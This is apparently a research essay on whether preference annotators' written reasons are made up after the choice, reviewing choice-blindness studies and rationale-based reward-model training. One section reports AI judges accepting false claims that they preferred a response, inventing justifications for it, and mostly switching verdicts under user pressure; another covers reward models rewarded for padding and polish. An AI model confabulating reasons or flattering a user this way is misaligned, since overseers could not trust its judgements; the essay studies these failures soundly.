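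A written reason can describe something the annotator considered, justify the choice, and report what caused it, but it doesn't always do all three. Suppose an annotator weighs accuracy against the fun of the experiment in response B, can't decide, and clicks on the right-hand response, which happens to be B. The experiment was a real consideration and is a decent justification. But the annotator would have chosen A if B had been on the left, so B's position on the screen settled the choice.

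A rationale is post-hoc if the annotator composes it after choosing and it doesn't report what produced the choice. People can describe a choice accurately after making it, so a rationale written afterwards isn't necessarily post-hoc. Whether a rationale is post-hoc matters more for some uses than others. ReCouPLe trains the reward to differ along the stated reason, so that reason has to be what caused the choice. Someone checking whether response B contains an error only needs the annotator to have pointed to a real one, even if it didn't cause the choice.

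### Identical stockings

The best-known evidence that people misreport the causes of their choices comes from a shop survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

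This was a forced choice on an exact tie. A reward model trained on these choices would have given the rightmost pair a margin of almost log 4, or 1.4, over the leftmost because of position alone. Developers can cancel that effect in the labels by randomising the order of responses, but an annotator's false explanation would still be in the data.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for a reason often look for something that would plausibly cause such a choice, such as the knit or sheerness of the stockings, instead of consulting their memory of choosing. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application in which five details varied, including the applicant's looks and whether she had spilled coffee. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who saw only a summary of each detail, predicted its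 effect.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The correlations are rough because each is based on only five details. Still, the readers' reports matched the outsiders' guesses much more consistently than they matched the truth. The reports about intelligence were accurate, but no more so than the outsiders' predictions. Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggest counting a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, an annotator's note would have to contain something true about the choice that a stranger could not have worked out from the pair and the label.

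They also list weaknesses in their own studies. They picked situations in which they expected participants to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also don't show that people can never report causes accurately.

The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics test whether people can introspect the causes of a decision process, when they should test whether people can introspect the process itself. For example, a shopper might truthfully report comparing how sheer the stockings felt, even though position influenced which pair seemed sheerest. The report would accurately describe what the shopper considered, even though it got the cause wrong.

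### Swapped photographs

The stockings study revealed the effect of position only across a group, so it couldn't show which individual explanations were wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to solve this problem. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used the trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

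Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes every swap they identified or might have identified afterwards. Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces looked quite different, they immediately noticed no more than 27%. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Some explanations fitted only the photograph the participant was holding, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in the photograph was solemn. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and of swapped ones.

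### Swapped chatbot responses

Wu tried the same trick on preference annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of their choices, they saw a page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to justify the selection. On four of those pages, the response was the one they had rejected. The pages didn't label the response A or B or show the other one.

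Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swap trials, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). For 39 of the 50 participants, all four swaps did. Wu then used language models to sort the justifications by the response they described, and checked the results by hand:

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
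| Traces to the response the participant originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Traces to the swapped response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too generic to trace | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, a user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response explaining that Venus shines brightly in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The justification page instead showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and sun. The participant praised this as "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness. The chosen response didn't make that claim, so it can't have been why the participant chose it.

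A generic justification, such as "Good response. I like it", would fit almost any choice. It is also sometimes unclear which of the two traceable groups a justification belongs to. When a second set of language models reviewed the justifications traced to the swapped response, they moved 13 to other categories.

### Fifteen model judges

Language models are a common substitute for human annotators, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen of them. Each model judged 200 pairs and explained its choices. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate.

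When told they had preferred the response they had rejected, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, first chose response B and called A unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as clear and focused and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

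These models could see their first answer, so they only had to read it to catch the error. In another version, the first answer contained only a choice, without an explanation. Acceptance of false claims then rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most strikingly from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1. Six models still caught nearly every false claim, and acceptance fell in one model. Wu's abstract reports a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", but most of the models did not show a rise that large.

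Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu named the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that Wu tested properly, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. When a model switches and then explains its new choice, the explanation justifies that choice, but the user's remark caused the switch.

Wu also found that models were more likely to accept the false claim when their first preference had disagreed with the human label in the dataset. Wu calls these preferences "weak", but a model can disagree with an annotator and still be confident, so disagreement is only an indirect measure of how close the choice was.

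### From missed swaps to made-up reasons

These experiments can seem to show that annotators' rationales are generally made up. The argument has three steps:

1. People can fluently justify a choice they did not make.
2. So a fluent rationale doesn't prove that its writer knows what caused the choice.
3. So ordinary rationales are post-hoc.

The experiments with faces and chatbot responses establish the first step, and the second follows from it. The third doesn't follow, because the experiments show that a stated reason isn't proof of what produced the choice, but they don't show that most stated reasons are wrong.

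If people write equally fluently whether or not they know what produced their choice, a rationale's fluency is not evidence of whether it reports the cause. Fluency then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so by Bayes' rule, if 70% of ordinary rationales report the cause, 70% of fluent ones do too. The same holds if the figure is 20%. A sceptic therefore needs some other reason to think the figure is low.

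People may explain real and swapped choices in similar ways for different reasons, so the similarity alone doesn't show that they normally make up their explanations. Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility as a "radical" reading, under which the claim that people report their reasons truthfully is the one that needs an argument. In an ordinary trial, one annotator might remember what mattered, while another might search the page for something to praise. Their rationales would look alike because both would be writing about the same response.

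Swapping the responses distinguishes these two annotators, because one working from memory would justify the original choice, while one working from the page would justify the response now shown as chosen. In Wu's trials where the swap went unnoticed, 111 justifications could be traced to one response, and 69 of them (62%) matched the original choice. People working only from the page would not have written these 69. The swap may also exaggerate how often people rely on the page, since it gives them misleading evidence that ordinary annotators never see.

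However, the 62% does not measure how often participants gave the real reason for their choice. A participant might have chosen a response for its length and then justified the choice with something they remembered it saying about Columbus. That justification would trace to the original response, even though length was the cause. These 69 cases show that people remembered what they had read, and may show which considerations they weighed.

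Some participants also knew more than you would infer from the 91% figure. Eleven of the 50 caught at least one swap during the task, and nine others described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so 40% showed some awareness. Those nine may have kept quiet out of politeness, or they may have worked it out only when the questionnaire prompted them to think back, so silence during the task doesn't prove that someone noticed nothing.

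### Forgetting what one chose

Participants may also miss a swap because they forget which response they chose. They could have had a clear reason when choosing and later trusted the heading. This is plausible in Wu's study, where each participant read 40 unfamiliar responses.

Johansson and colleagues consider forgetting and several related explanations, including the possibility that people never stored enough detail about the faces. They call these explanations viable but in conflict with popular theories of choice, in which an intention guides an action and does not vanish within two seconds. They also have "no doubt" that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them, which suggests that many participants could have noticed but had no reason to check.

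Developers could ask annotators to write the rationale while comparing the responses. This could help if annotators forget their reasons, but not if they never had access to what caused their choice.

Wu argues that it doesn't matter whether some participants noticed the swap without saying so, because annotation platforms record labels, and a participant who silently accepts a swap produces the same corrupted label as one who misses it. But an ordinary platform records the annotator's click and doesn't swap the response afterwards. In Wu's experiment, a missed swap would corrupt the rationale, while the original click would still correctly record the choice. The 91% therefore doesn't estimate how many labels or rationales are wrong in ordinary data. Wu also acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen, which would make it harder to lose track of which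 one was chosen.

### When people can report accurately

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that people can report information they paid attention to, especially if asked while it is still in short-term memory. If they never paid attention to the information or have forgotten it, they have to infer an answer. Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked for this second kind of information. In some, people had to explain why they had behaved differently from participants in another group, whom they had never seen.

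People's reports are more reliable when a researcher asks what they were thinking during a particular choice, immediately after it, instead of why they generally choose as they do. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Schwartz in which people sorted cards and gave their reasons. The reasons were consistent with where they put the cards in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In another card-sorting study, people announced where they would put each card and then put it elsewhere in only 11 of 34,408 trials.

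Card sorting is a favourable case, though, because the sorter consciously applies a rule. An annotator comparing two explanations of the sky may have no such rule. Ericsson and Simon themselves say they can only speculate about what people attended to in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, because those studies weren't designed to find out.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. Their example is car mechanics, who can say how they decide between an ignition fault and a carburettor fault because they have learned explicit rules for it. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this accuracy to knowledge of the rules rather than introspection, but the difference may not matter to a developer who only wants accurate reasons.

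Both accounts imply that some of the reasons annotators give deserve more trust than others. An annotator who rejects a response after finding a wrong date has noticed the error, and an error is a plausible reason to reject a response. An annotator swayed by a response's position or tidy layout may not have noticed the influence, or may think it too trivial to have mattered. Annotators are therefore likely to mention factual errors in their notes more reliably than layout.

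Ericsson and Simon also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a verbal report is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out. A note that doesn't mention layout is therefore weak evidence that layout didn't affect the choice.

Asking for reasons can also change the choice. According to Ericsson and Simon, putting thoughts into words affects thinking only when the instructions require information that people wouldn't otherwise attend to. An annotator who knows they must give a written reason might check for factual errors, find one they would otherwise have missed, and base their choice on it. A rationale that names the error would then accurately report a cause of the choice.

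### How much of a preference can be put into words

An annotator who knows exactly why they prefer something might still lack the words to explain it. In the Stanford-led study *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's shared preferences written criteria can capture. They collected 317 million real judgements of 2.8 million texts, without asking anyone for reasons. The judgements included whether a journal or conference accepted a paper, whether programmers merged a piece of code and how many people upvoted a joke.

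They then compared two predictors of these judgements. The first used only scores on explicit criteria, some checked by programs and others by a language model following a written description. The second was a language model trained on the texts themselves as well as the scores, so it could pick up patterns that no criterion described. They used AUROC, or AUC for short, to measure how reliably each predictor ranked favoured texts above unfavoured ones. Guessing scores 0.5, so

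articulable share = (AUC with criteria only − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulable share is 0.165/0.292, or 57%.

The criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied more. The criteria missed up to 28% of the shared preference in one coding task and up to 26% in one mathematics task. They captured about 85% for upvotes on jokes, which was more than the researchers had expected. Votes by large communities were generally harder to capture than selections by editors or judges.

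A low share might only mean that the researchers had missed some good criteria, so they used four automated methods to propose criteria and estimated the value of any they hadn't found. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668. They also adjusted for features unrelated to quality, such as the time of day a post was made, which could have inflated the full model's score.

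A high share shows that some set of written criteria can predict people's judgements, but not that those people could have stated the criteria themselves. Machines proposed most of the criteria because the criteria predicted the outcome, and a criterion can predict a choice without causing it. Results from a mathematics site also suggest caution about plausible reasons. Someone who accepts an answer there might say they chose it because it was correct, but programs that checked for correctness barely predicted acceptance, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria, which included having a brief and clear argument, reached 0.65 to 0.66. However, the programs may have been poor at recognising correct answers.

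A low share is also hard to interpret, because a person may be able to state a criterion that a language model can't apply reliably. When two people read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, they named qualities such as clear writing, novelty and a twist at the end, but often struggled to describe them further. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the gap measures tacit knowledge, which people have but can't state.

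The study also covers only shared preferences, not individual taste. It reports results for whole tasks, not separately for pairs that people found hard to tell apart. An annotator may be able to explain why a good proof beats a bad one but not why they slightly prefer one good proof to another.

### Why ties invite made-up reasons

When one response is clearly better, the difference in quality usually causes the choice and is also the obvious reason to write down. As the responses get closer in quality, minor influences decide more of the choices. Suppose that appearing on the right adds 0.4 to a response's margin and appearing on the left subtracts 0.4. With a true margin of 4, moving the better response from left to right raises its chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. With a true margin of 2, the same move adds 8 points, and in an exact tie it adds 20. Random error settles the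 rest of the ties and, like position, gives the annotator no reason to write down.

If the form requires a winner and a rationale, the annotator must still write something in the winner's favour. Two long responses differ in many ways that would sound like convincing reasons for the choice but had no effect on it. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports under the opposite conditions.

The kind of tie determines what the annotator makes up. If the responses are equal, an annotator who writes that one is more accurate has made up the difference. In the sky pair, A is more accurate, and the annotator did weigh that, but the rationale falsely implies that accuracy settled the choice.

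Studies of people provide only weak evidence for this argument. Nisbett and Wilson report a position effect for both identical stockings and four different nightgowns, but they don't compare how often people gave false reasons in the two studies. Johansson and colleagues found that people were no worse at noticing swaps between similar faces than between dissimilar ones. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because two faces can look very different and be equally attractive, which makes similarity a poor measure of how close the choice was.

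Wu concludes that close pairs are the most susceptible to choice blindness, and wrong labels did the most damage on those same pairs in Wu's label-corruption experiment. But the evidence for greater susceptibility comes from the model judges and an indirect measure of weak preference. Wu didn't sort the human trials by how strongly people preferred one response, so the human experiment doesn't test whether made-up reasons are more common for close pairs.

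A small change to the experiment would test this. Before seeing the justification page, annotators could rate the strength of each preference, with a tie as one option. If justifications were traced to the swapped response in 21% of trials with strong preferences and 35% of trials with slight ones, detecting the difference would take about 160 swaps in each group, or 320 in total, compared with Wu's 200. Repeated trials from the same annotators would raise the number further. For pairs marked as ties, the page could present either response as the annotator's choice, and the researchers could count how many annotators defended it instead of objecting that they hadn't picked a winner.

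## Whether reasons written after the choice can still help

Suppose a parent asks why the sky is blue. Response C answers correctly in a warm, patient tone. Response D is brisker and gives a wrong explanation, that the sky reflects the sea. An annotator picks C for its tone without noticing D's mistake. When asked for a reason, the annotator rereads D, notices the mistake and writes that D gets the science wrong.

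That rationale is post-hoc, because the error played no part in the choice. But it is true and a better reason to prefer C than the tone was. It is useful to a developer who wants a reward model to recognise good answers, though it would mislead one who wanted to know what would change this annotator's mind, since correcting D's scientific error would not have helped D win.

Suppose a second annotator picks D because they believe its claim that the sky reflects the sea, and writes, "D gives the real cause." This rationale accurately reports why the annotator chose D, but training on it would teach a reward model to reward a false claim.

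A reason can be true and relevant to quality whether or not it caused the choice. Choice blindness, in which people defend a response they rejected, bears only on whether the reason caused the choice.

### What a search for excuses can find

Looking for a justification can even add information to an arbitrary choice. Suppose two responses each have an independent 30% chance of containing a factual error. An annotator picks one for its tone, then searches only the other for errors and finds any that exist.

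| What the developer knows | Only the rejected response has an error | Both or neither have one | Only the chosen response has an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice alone | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| The annotator cites an error | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| The annotator cites no error | 0% | 70% | 30% |

The choice alone carries no information about accuracy, but a cited error does, even though the annotator was only looking for a way to justify the choice. This assumes annotators never invent errors. If they also cite a nonexistent error in a fifth of the rejected responses that are error-free, about 32% of the cited errors are false, so someone has to check them.

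### Explanations written from a known winner

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, built a reward model from rationales that were post-hoc by construction. The model judges AI-generated and AI-edited images. Its training data began as about 80,000 human preferences with no reasons attached, and the researchers added the reasons in three steps:

1. A teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, sees the request, both images and the human's choice. It compares the images on up to four aspects, such as how well each follows the request. For each aspect it gives both images a score from 1 to 4 and names a winner.
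2. The teacher then reads its explanation again without the human's choice and says which image the explanation favours. The researchers keep the explanation only if the answer matches the choice, as about 72% did.
3. A student model with 8 billion parameters learns to write such explanations without seeing the choice.

The method comes from a lower limit on the probability that the student gives to the human's choice. Write x for the request and images, y for the choice and z for an explanation. The teacher writes explanations with probability q and the student with probability P. Then

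log P(y | x) ≥ E_q[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

The first term on the right is an average over the teacher's explanations, and it is high when those explanations predict the choice. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the teacher's explanations are from those the student would write without knowing the choice. Step 2 raises the first term, and step 3 reduces the second.

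Wang and colleagues call a rationale explanatory if it contains enough information to predict the preference. The formula does not require the rationale to be true or to have influenced anyone.

They also describe step 2 as a way to reject hallucinations, but the prompt for that step includes the request and the explanation without the images. If the human chose image A, and the teacher gives image B a low score because it wrongly claims that B's lettering is distorted, the explanation passes. The filter can only remove explanations that favour the image the human didn't choose, or neither image.

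The student nevertheless learned to predict human preferences well. The table compares it with the same 8-billion-parameter model before training, with a copy trained on the teacher's output without the hint about the winner, and with the teacher itself:

| Test | Before training | Trained without the hint | Trained on explanations of the human choice | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRB2, generated images | 59.4% | 57.4% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
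| MMRB2, edited images | 61.7% | 65.6% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| EditReward-Bench | 51.9% | 56.8% | 66.2% | 64.2% |
| GenAI-Bench, generated images | 55.1% | 59.3% | 69.8% | 66.9% |
| GenAI-Bench, edited images | 50.1% | 62.8% | 80.1% | 76.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two trained models to their way of producing rationales. But the model trained without the hint apparently never received the human preferences, so the gap reflects the value of 80,000 human labels as well as that of the explanations. Training the same model on those labels without explanations would have separated the two effects. The nearest comparison is with EditReward-7B, a model from the project that supplied the editing pairs, which gives only scores. A version of the student built on a different 7-billion-parameter model beat it by 1.3 to 10 points on the three editing tests, though the two may differ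 in other ways.

The explanations also seem usable as a training signal for image generators. Reinforcement learning with the student as the judge raised the score of the generator FLUX.1-dev from 61.0 to 70.3 on UniGenBench++, a test of how well images match requests. The much larger teacher raised it to 66.5 as the judge, and a reward model that gives only scores lowered it slightly, to 60.1.

### Reasoning before the verdict or after it

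An older experiment was less encouraging. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge pairs from UltraFeedback. In one version, the model reasoned about each pair and then named a winner without help. Fine-tuning it on the reasoning that reached the right verdict left its accuracy on new UltraFeedback pairs at about 67%. Using DPO to favour reasoning that reached right verdicts over reasoning that reached wrong ones raised accuracy to 73.9%.

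In another version, the prompt named the winner and asked for an explanation of why it was better. Fine-tuning on these explanations matched the DPO result on UltraFeedback. But on RewardBench, which covers other kinds of prompts, the model trained on explanations scored below the original model's 77.8%, while the DPO version scored 81.9%. The same thing happened when Mahan and colleagues trained on mathematics, code and logic problems.

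They hypothesize that the explanations differed from what the model would write when judging for itself, so it could imitate them on familiar pairs but wrote something else on new tasks. Another result fits this hypothesis. When GPT-4 supplied the reasoning for the first round of training, without being told the winner, accuracy on RewardBench was only 69.6%. Two more rounds on the model's own reasoning raised it to 78.3%. Unfamiliar reasoning can therefore do harm even if it isn't post-hoc.

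Mahan and colleagues also used different learning rates: 0.00002 for fine-tuning on explanations and 0.000001 for the unaided versions. A learning rate twenty times as high can make a model lose general skills, whatever text it trains on. The experiment suggests that explanations of a known winner may not transfer to new tasks, but it doesn't show that knowing the winner was the cause.

### Changing the quality of the explanations

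Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, trained chatbots directly on such explanations. They added one term to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(m) − γ log π(r)

Here m is the DPO margin in favour of the winner, γ is a weight, and π(r) is the probability the model gives to the rationale r, given the prompt, both responses and which one won. The model therefore learns to explain the preference as well as to follow it. Language models wrote all the rationales after being told which response won.

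With Mistral-7B and the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed 9,000 pairs to reach a win rate of about 60% against the starting model. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%. Some of this gain may come from brevity, since the model trained with rationales wrote answers less than a fifth as long and the AI judge's prompt listed conciseness as one of its three criteria. Rationales also raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, including on a version that corrects for length.

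Just and colleagues then trained one model on rationales shuffled so that each explained some other pair, and another on rationales with their meaning reversed. In head-to-head comparisons with models trained on the original rationales, the model trained on shuffled rationales won less than 1% of the time and lost 99%, while the one trained on reversed rationales won 10% and lost 87%.

The content of a rationale clearly matters, even when it is written after the choice. But these comparisons exaggerate how much good rationales help, because the same model learns to write both rationales and answers, and training it to produce irrelevant text could ruin its answers. Comparing shuffled rationales with ordinary DPO, which uses no rationales, would have shown how much harm the shuffled ones do.

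### Writing the reason first

Researchers can look up a claim to check whether it is true, but they need an experiment to find out how a reason relates to the choice. The simplest experiment is to collect the reason earlier. Annotators could note the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before they see the buttons for choosing, so that they have no recorded choice to defend.

A developer could have annotators write their notes before choosing for a random half of the pairs, and after choosing for the rest. If 60% of the notes written before the choice mentioned a strength of the rejected response, compared with 25% of those written after it, choosing first would be making annotators' reasons more one-sided.

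A note written before the choice still might not give the real reason for it. An annotator could settle on response C after its first friendly sentence, then write about its science while waiting for the buttons. Early notes can also be false, and writing them may change which response the annotator picks.

The test is especially useful for ties. In the original sky pair, where A is more accurate and B is more fun, the annotator can record both points in an early note before having to pick a winner. If they then pick A, the note still shows that the choice was difficult. The developer can also have someone predict choices from the early notes. If the predictions are right for 85% of clear pairs but only 50% of forced choices on tied pairs, the notes give the developer no reason to treat those forced choices as real preferences.

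### Hiding the verdict

A second test, from step 2 of *RationalRewards*, is to hide the verdict and see whether a reader can recover it from the rationale. If the reader can, the rationale favours one side clearly enough to predict the choice, but it may still be false or misreport what caused the choice. For example, "D gets the science wrong" points to C whether or not D contains an error. *R-Align* (2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for a reward model that names the right winner but justifies it with unsound reasoning, and such a model would pass this test easily.

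The developer should first remove any scores and any statement of the winner from the rationale. The test also needs a baseline, as Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found with a different kind of rationale in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They studied six datasets in which people had highlighted the words that supported a label, such as "personal attack" for a Wikipedia comment. They measured how much a trained classifier's confidence in its prediction fell when the classifier was given only the highlighted words, and when it was given only the rest of the text.

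The human highlights often scored poorly on both measures. Some left out necessary words, and others missed a second piece of evidence that was enough on its own. Sometimes the scores were low because the classifier had not learned the rule the person was applying. A rationale that scores poorly may therefore still be sound.

Some scores were also misleadingly high. People had highlighted nothing in comments without a personal attack, and the classifier predicted "no attack" even when given no text, so an empty rationale scored almost perfectly. Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the score for empty input. Suppose a classifier gives its prediction a probability of 90% with the full text, 80% with only the highlighted words and 70% with no text. The highlights recover half of the 20 percentage points that the full text adds. For preference data, the equivalent baseline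 is a reader who sees the two responses but no rationale.

On a tied pair, the recovery test favors a one-sided explanation over an honest one. If an annotator has to pick a winner, flips a coin, and defends A, a reader will easily recover A from the explanation. An honest note that A is more accurate and B is more fun would fail, because it doesn't show which one the annotator picked. The filter in *RationalRewards* has the same bias. The teacher may answer "tie" in step 2, but every label names a winner, so a balanced explanation can never pass.

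A calculation by Just and colleagues shows the problem in another way. They measure how much a rationale reveals about the label beyond what the responses already show. If the rationale always agrees with the label, the amount is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability that A wins, given the two responses. For a clear pair with p = 0.95, the rationale adds 0.29 bits. For a tie with p = 0.5, it adds 1 bit, the maximum. But if a coin-flip produced the label, that bit only shows how the coin fell.

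If annotators could mark ties, the right answer to recover for a tied pair is "tie". If they had to choose a winner, a developer could ask the teacher to explain why the first response is better, and then why the second is. If a checker finds both explanations equally accurate and persuasive, neither is evidence that the response it supports is better.

### Editing the cited feature

The most direct test of a rationale is to edit the feature it cites. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to reward models rather than people. A language model reads two responses that a reward model has scored and suggests features that may explain the difference in score. Another model adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The feature passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

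One prompt asked whether a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit were predators or prey. The reward model scored one answer 5.13 and the other 1.45, and the explainer's proposed reason was that bullet points or labels raised the score. Adding them to the lower-scoring answer raised its score by 1.21, and removing them from the higher-scoring answer reduced its score by 0.78. The feature passed the test, but with both edits the same answer would still have won by about 1.7 points. Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, so passing shows that a feature affects the score, but not that it decided the result.

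He and colleagues first taught the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's suggestions. They then used DPO to favour features that had passed both edits over features that had not. They tested it on 300 new pairs, with three features for each. They also ran a version of the recovery test, in which an AI judge saw both responses and one feature and said which response should score higher on that feature alone. The table gives the results with Qwen3-4B as the explainer:

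| Reward model | Winner recovered, before DPO | Winner recovered, after DPO | Passed both edits, before DPO | Passed both edits, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 73.6% | 91.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 60.8% | 86.2% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 78.5% | 86.8% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Training on the edits improved both measures, but a large gap between them remained. For FsfairX, at least 388 of the 900 features pointed to the right winner but failed at least one edit. Checking whether a feature points to the right winner is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it caused the choice. If the edits raised or lowered scores at random, about a quarter of the features would pass both, so the edit results before DPO were not much better than chance.

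A feature can affect the score and still be a bad reason to prefer a response. For RM-Mistral, the features that passed included padding and polished wording that added no substance. He and colleagues added such features to losing responses and trained the reward model to keep ranking those responses below the winners. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial features mislead reward models, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. On JudgeBench, a general test, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 62.2%.

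The test is harder to run on people. In the example with C and D, a researcher could correct D's science and ask the annotator to choose again. If the annotator still picks C, the error wasn't necessary for the choice. But the error could still have been enough on its own, since someone who disliked both the tone and the mistake might reject D for either one. Annotators may also remember their first answer. New annotators would avoid that problem, but their choices would show what influences people in general rather than what influenced the first annotator.

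With a tied pair, the choice may change even without an edit. An annotator who chooses at random will give a different answer on half of the repeats, so the researcher needs a control group that judges the unedited pair twice. Small effects also take many votes to detect. By Lee's formula, it takes about 1,050 votes to detect the effect of an edit that raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 55%.

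Incomparable responses can fail the test for a different reason. An annotator who is torn between A and B may stay torn after A becomes slightly more accurate, as in the small-improvement test, even though accuracy was a real consideration.

### Attaching reasons to the wrong pairs

Shuffling the rationales, as Just and colleagues did, shows whether they contain anything specific to their own pairs. If a reward model learns as much from shuffled rationales as from the originals, the benefit must come from something else, such as extra text or general statements about quality. If it learns less from the shuffled ones, the originals could still have been written after the choice, since a made-up reason can also refer to details of its own pair.

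A gentler version would give each pair a rationale from another pair with the same winner and a similar prompt. If readers recover the winner 85% of the time from the original rationales and 84% from the borrowed ones, they must be relying on clues such as "A is better" rather than on details of the responses.

To test whether reasons written after a choice can help with tied pairs, a developer could have experts judge the pairs without seeing the reasons, then ask other readers to predict the experts' verdicts. The annotators' forced choices would be the wrong thing to predict, because a reason may predict a forced choice perfectly and reveal nothing about quality. Some readers would get the original reasons, and others would get reasons written for other tied pairs. If the original reasons led to better predictions, they would contain useful evidence about which response was better, even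 if the annotators thought of it only after choosing.
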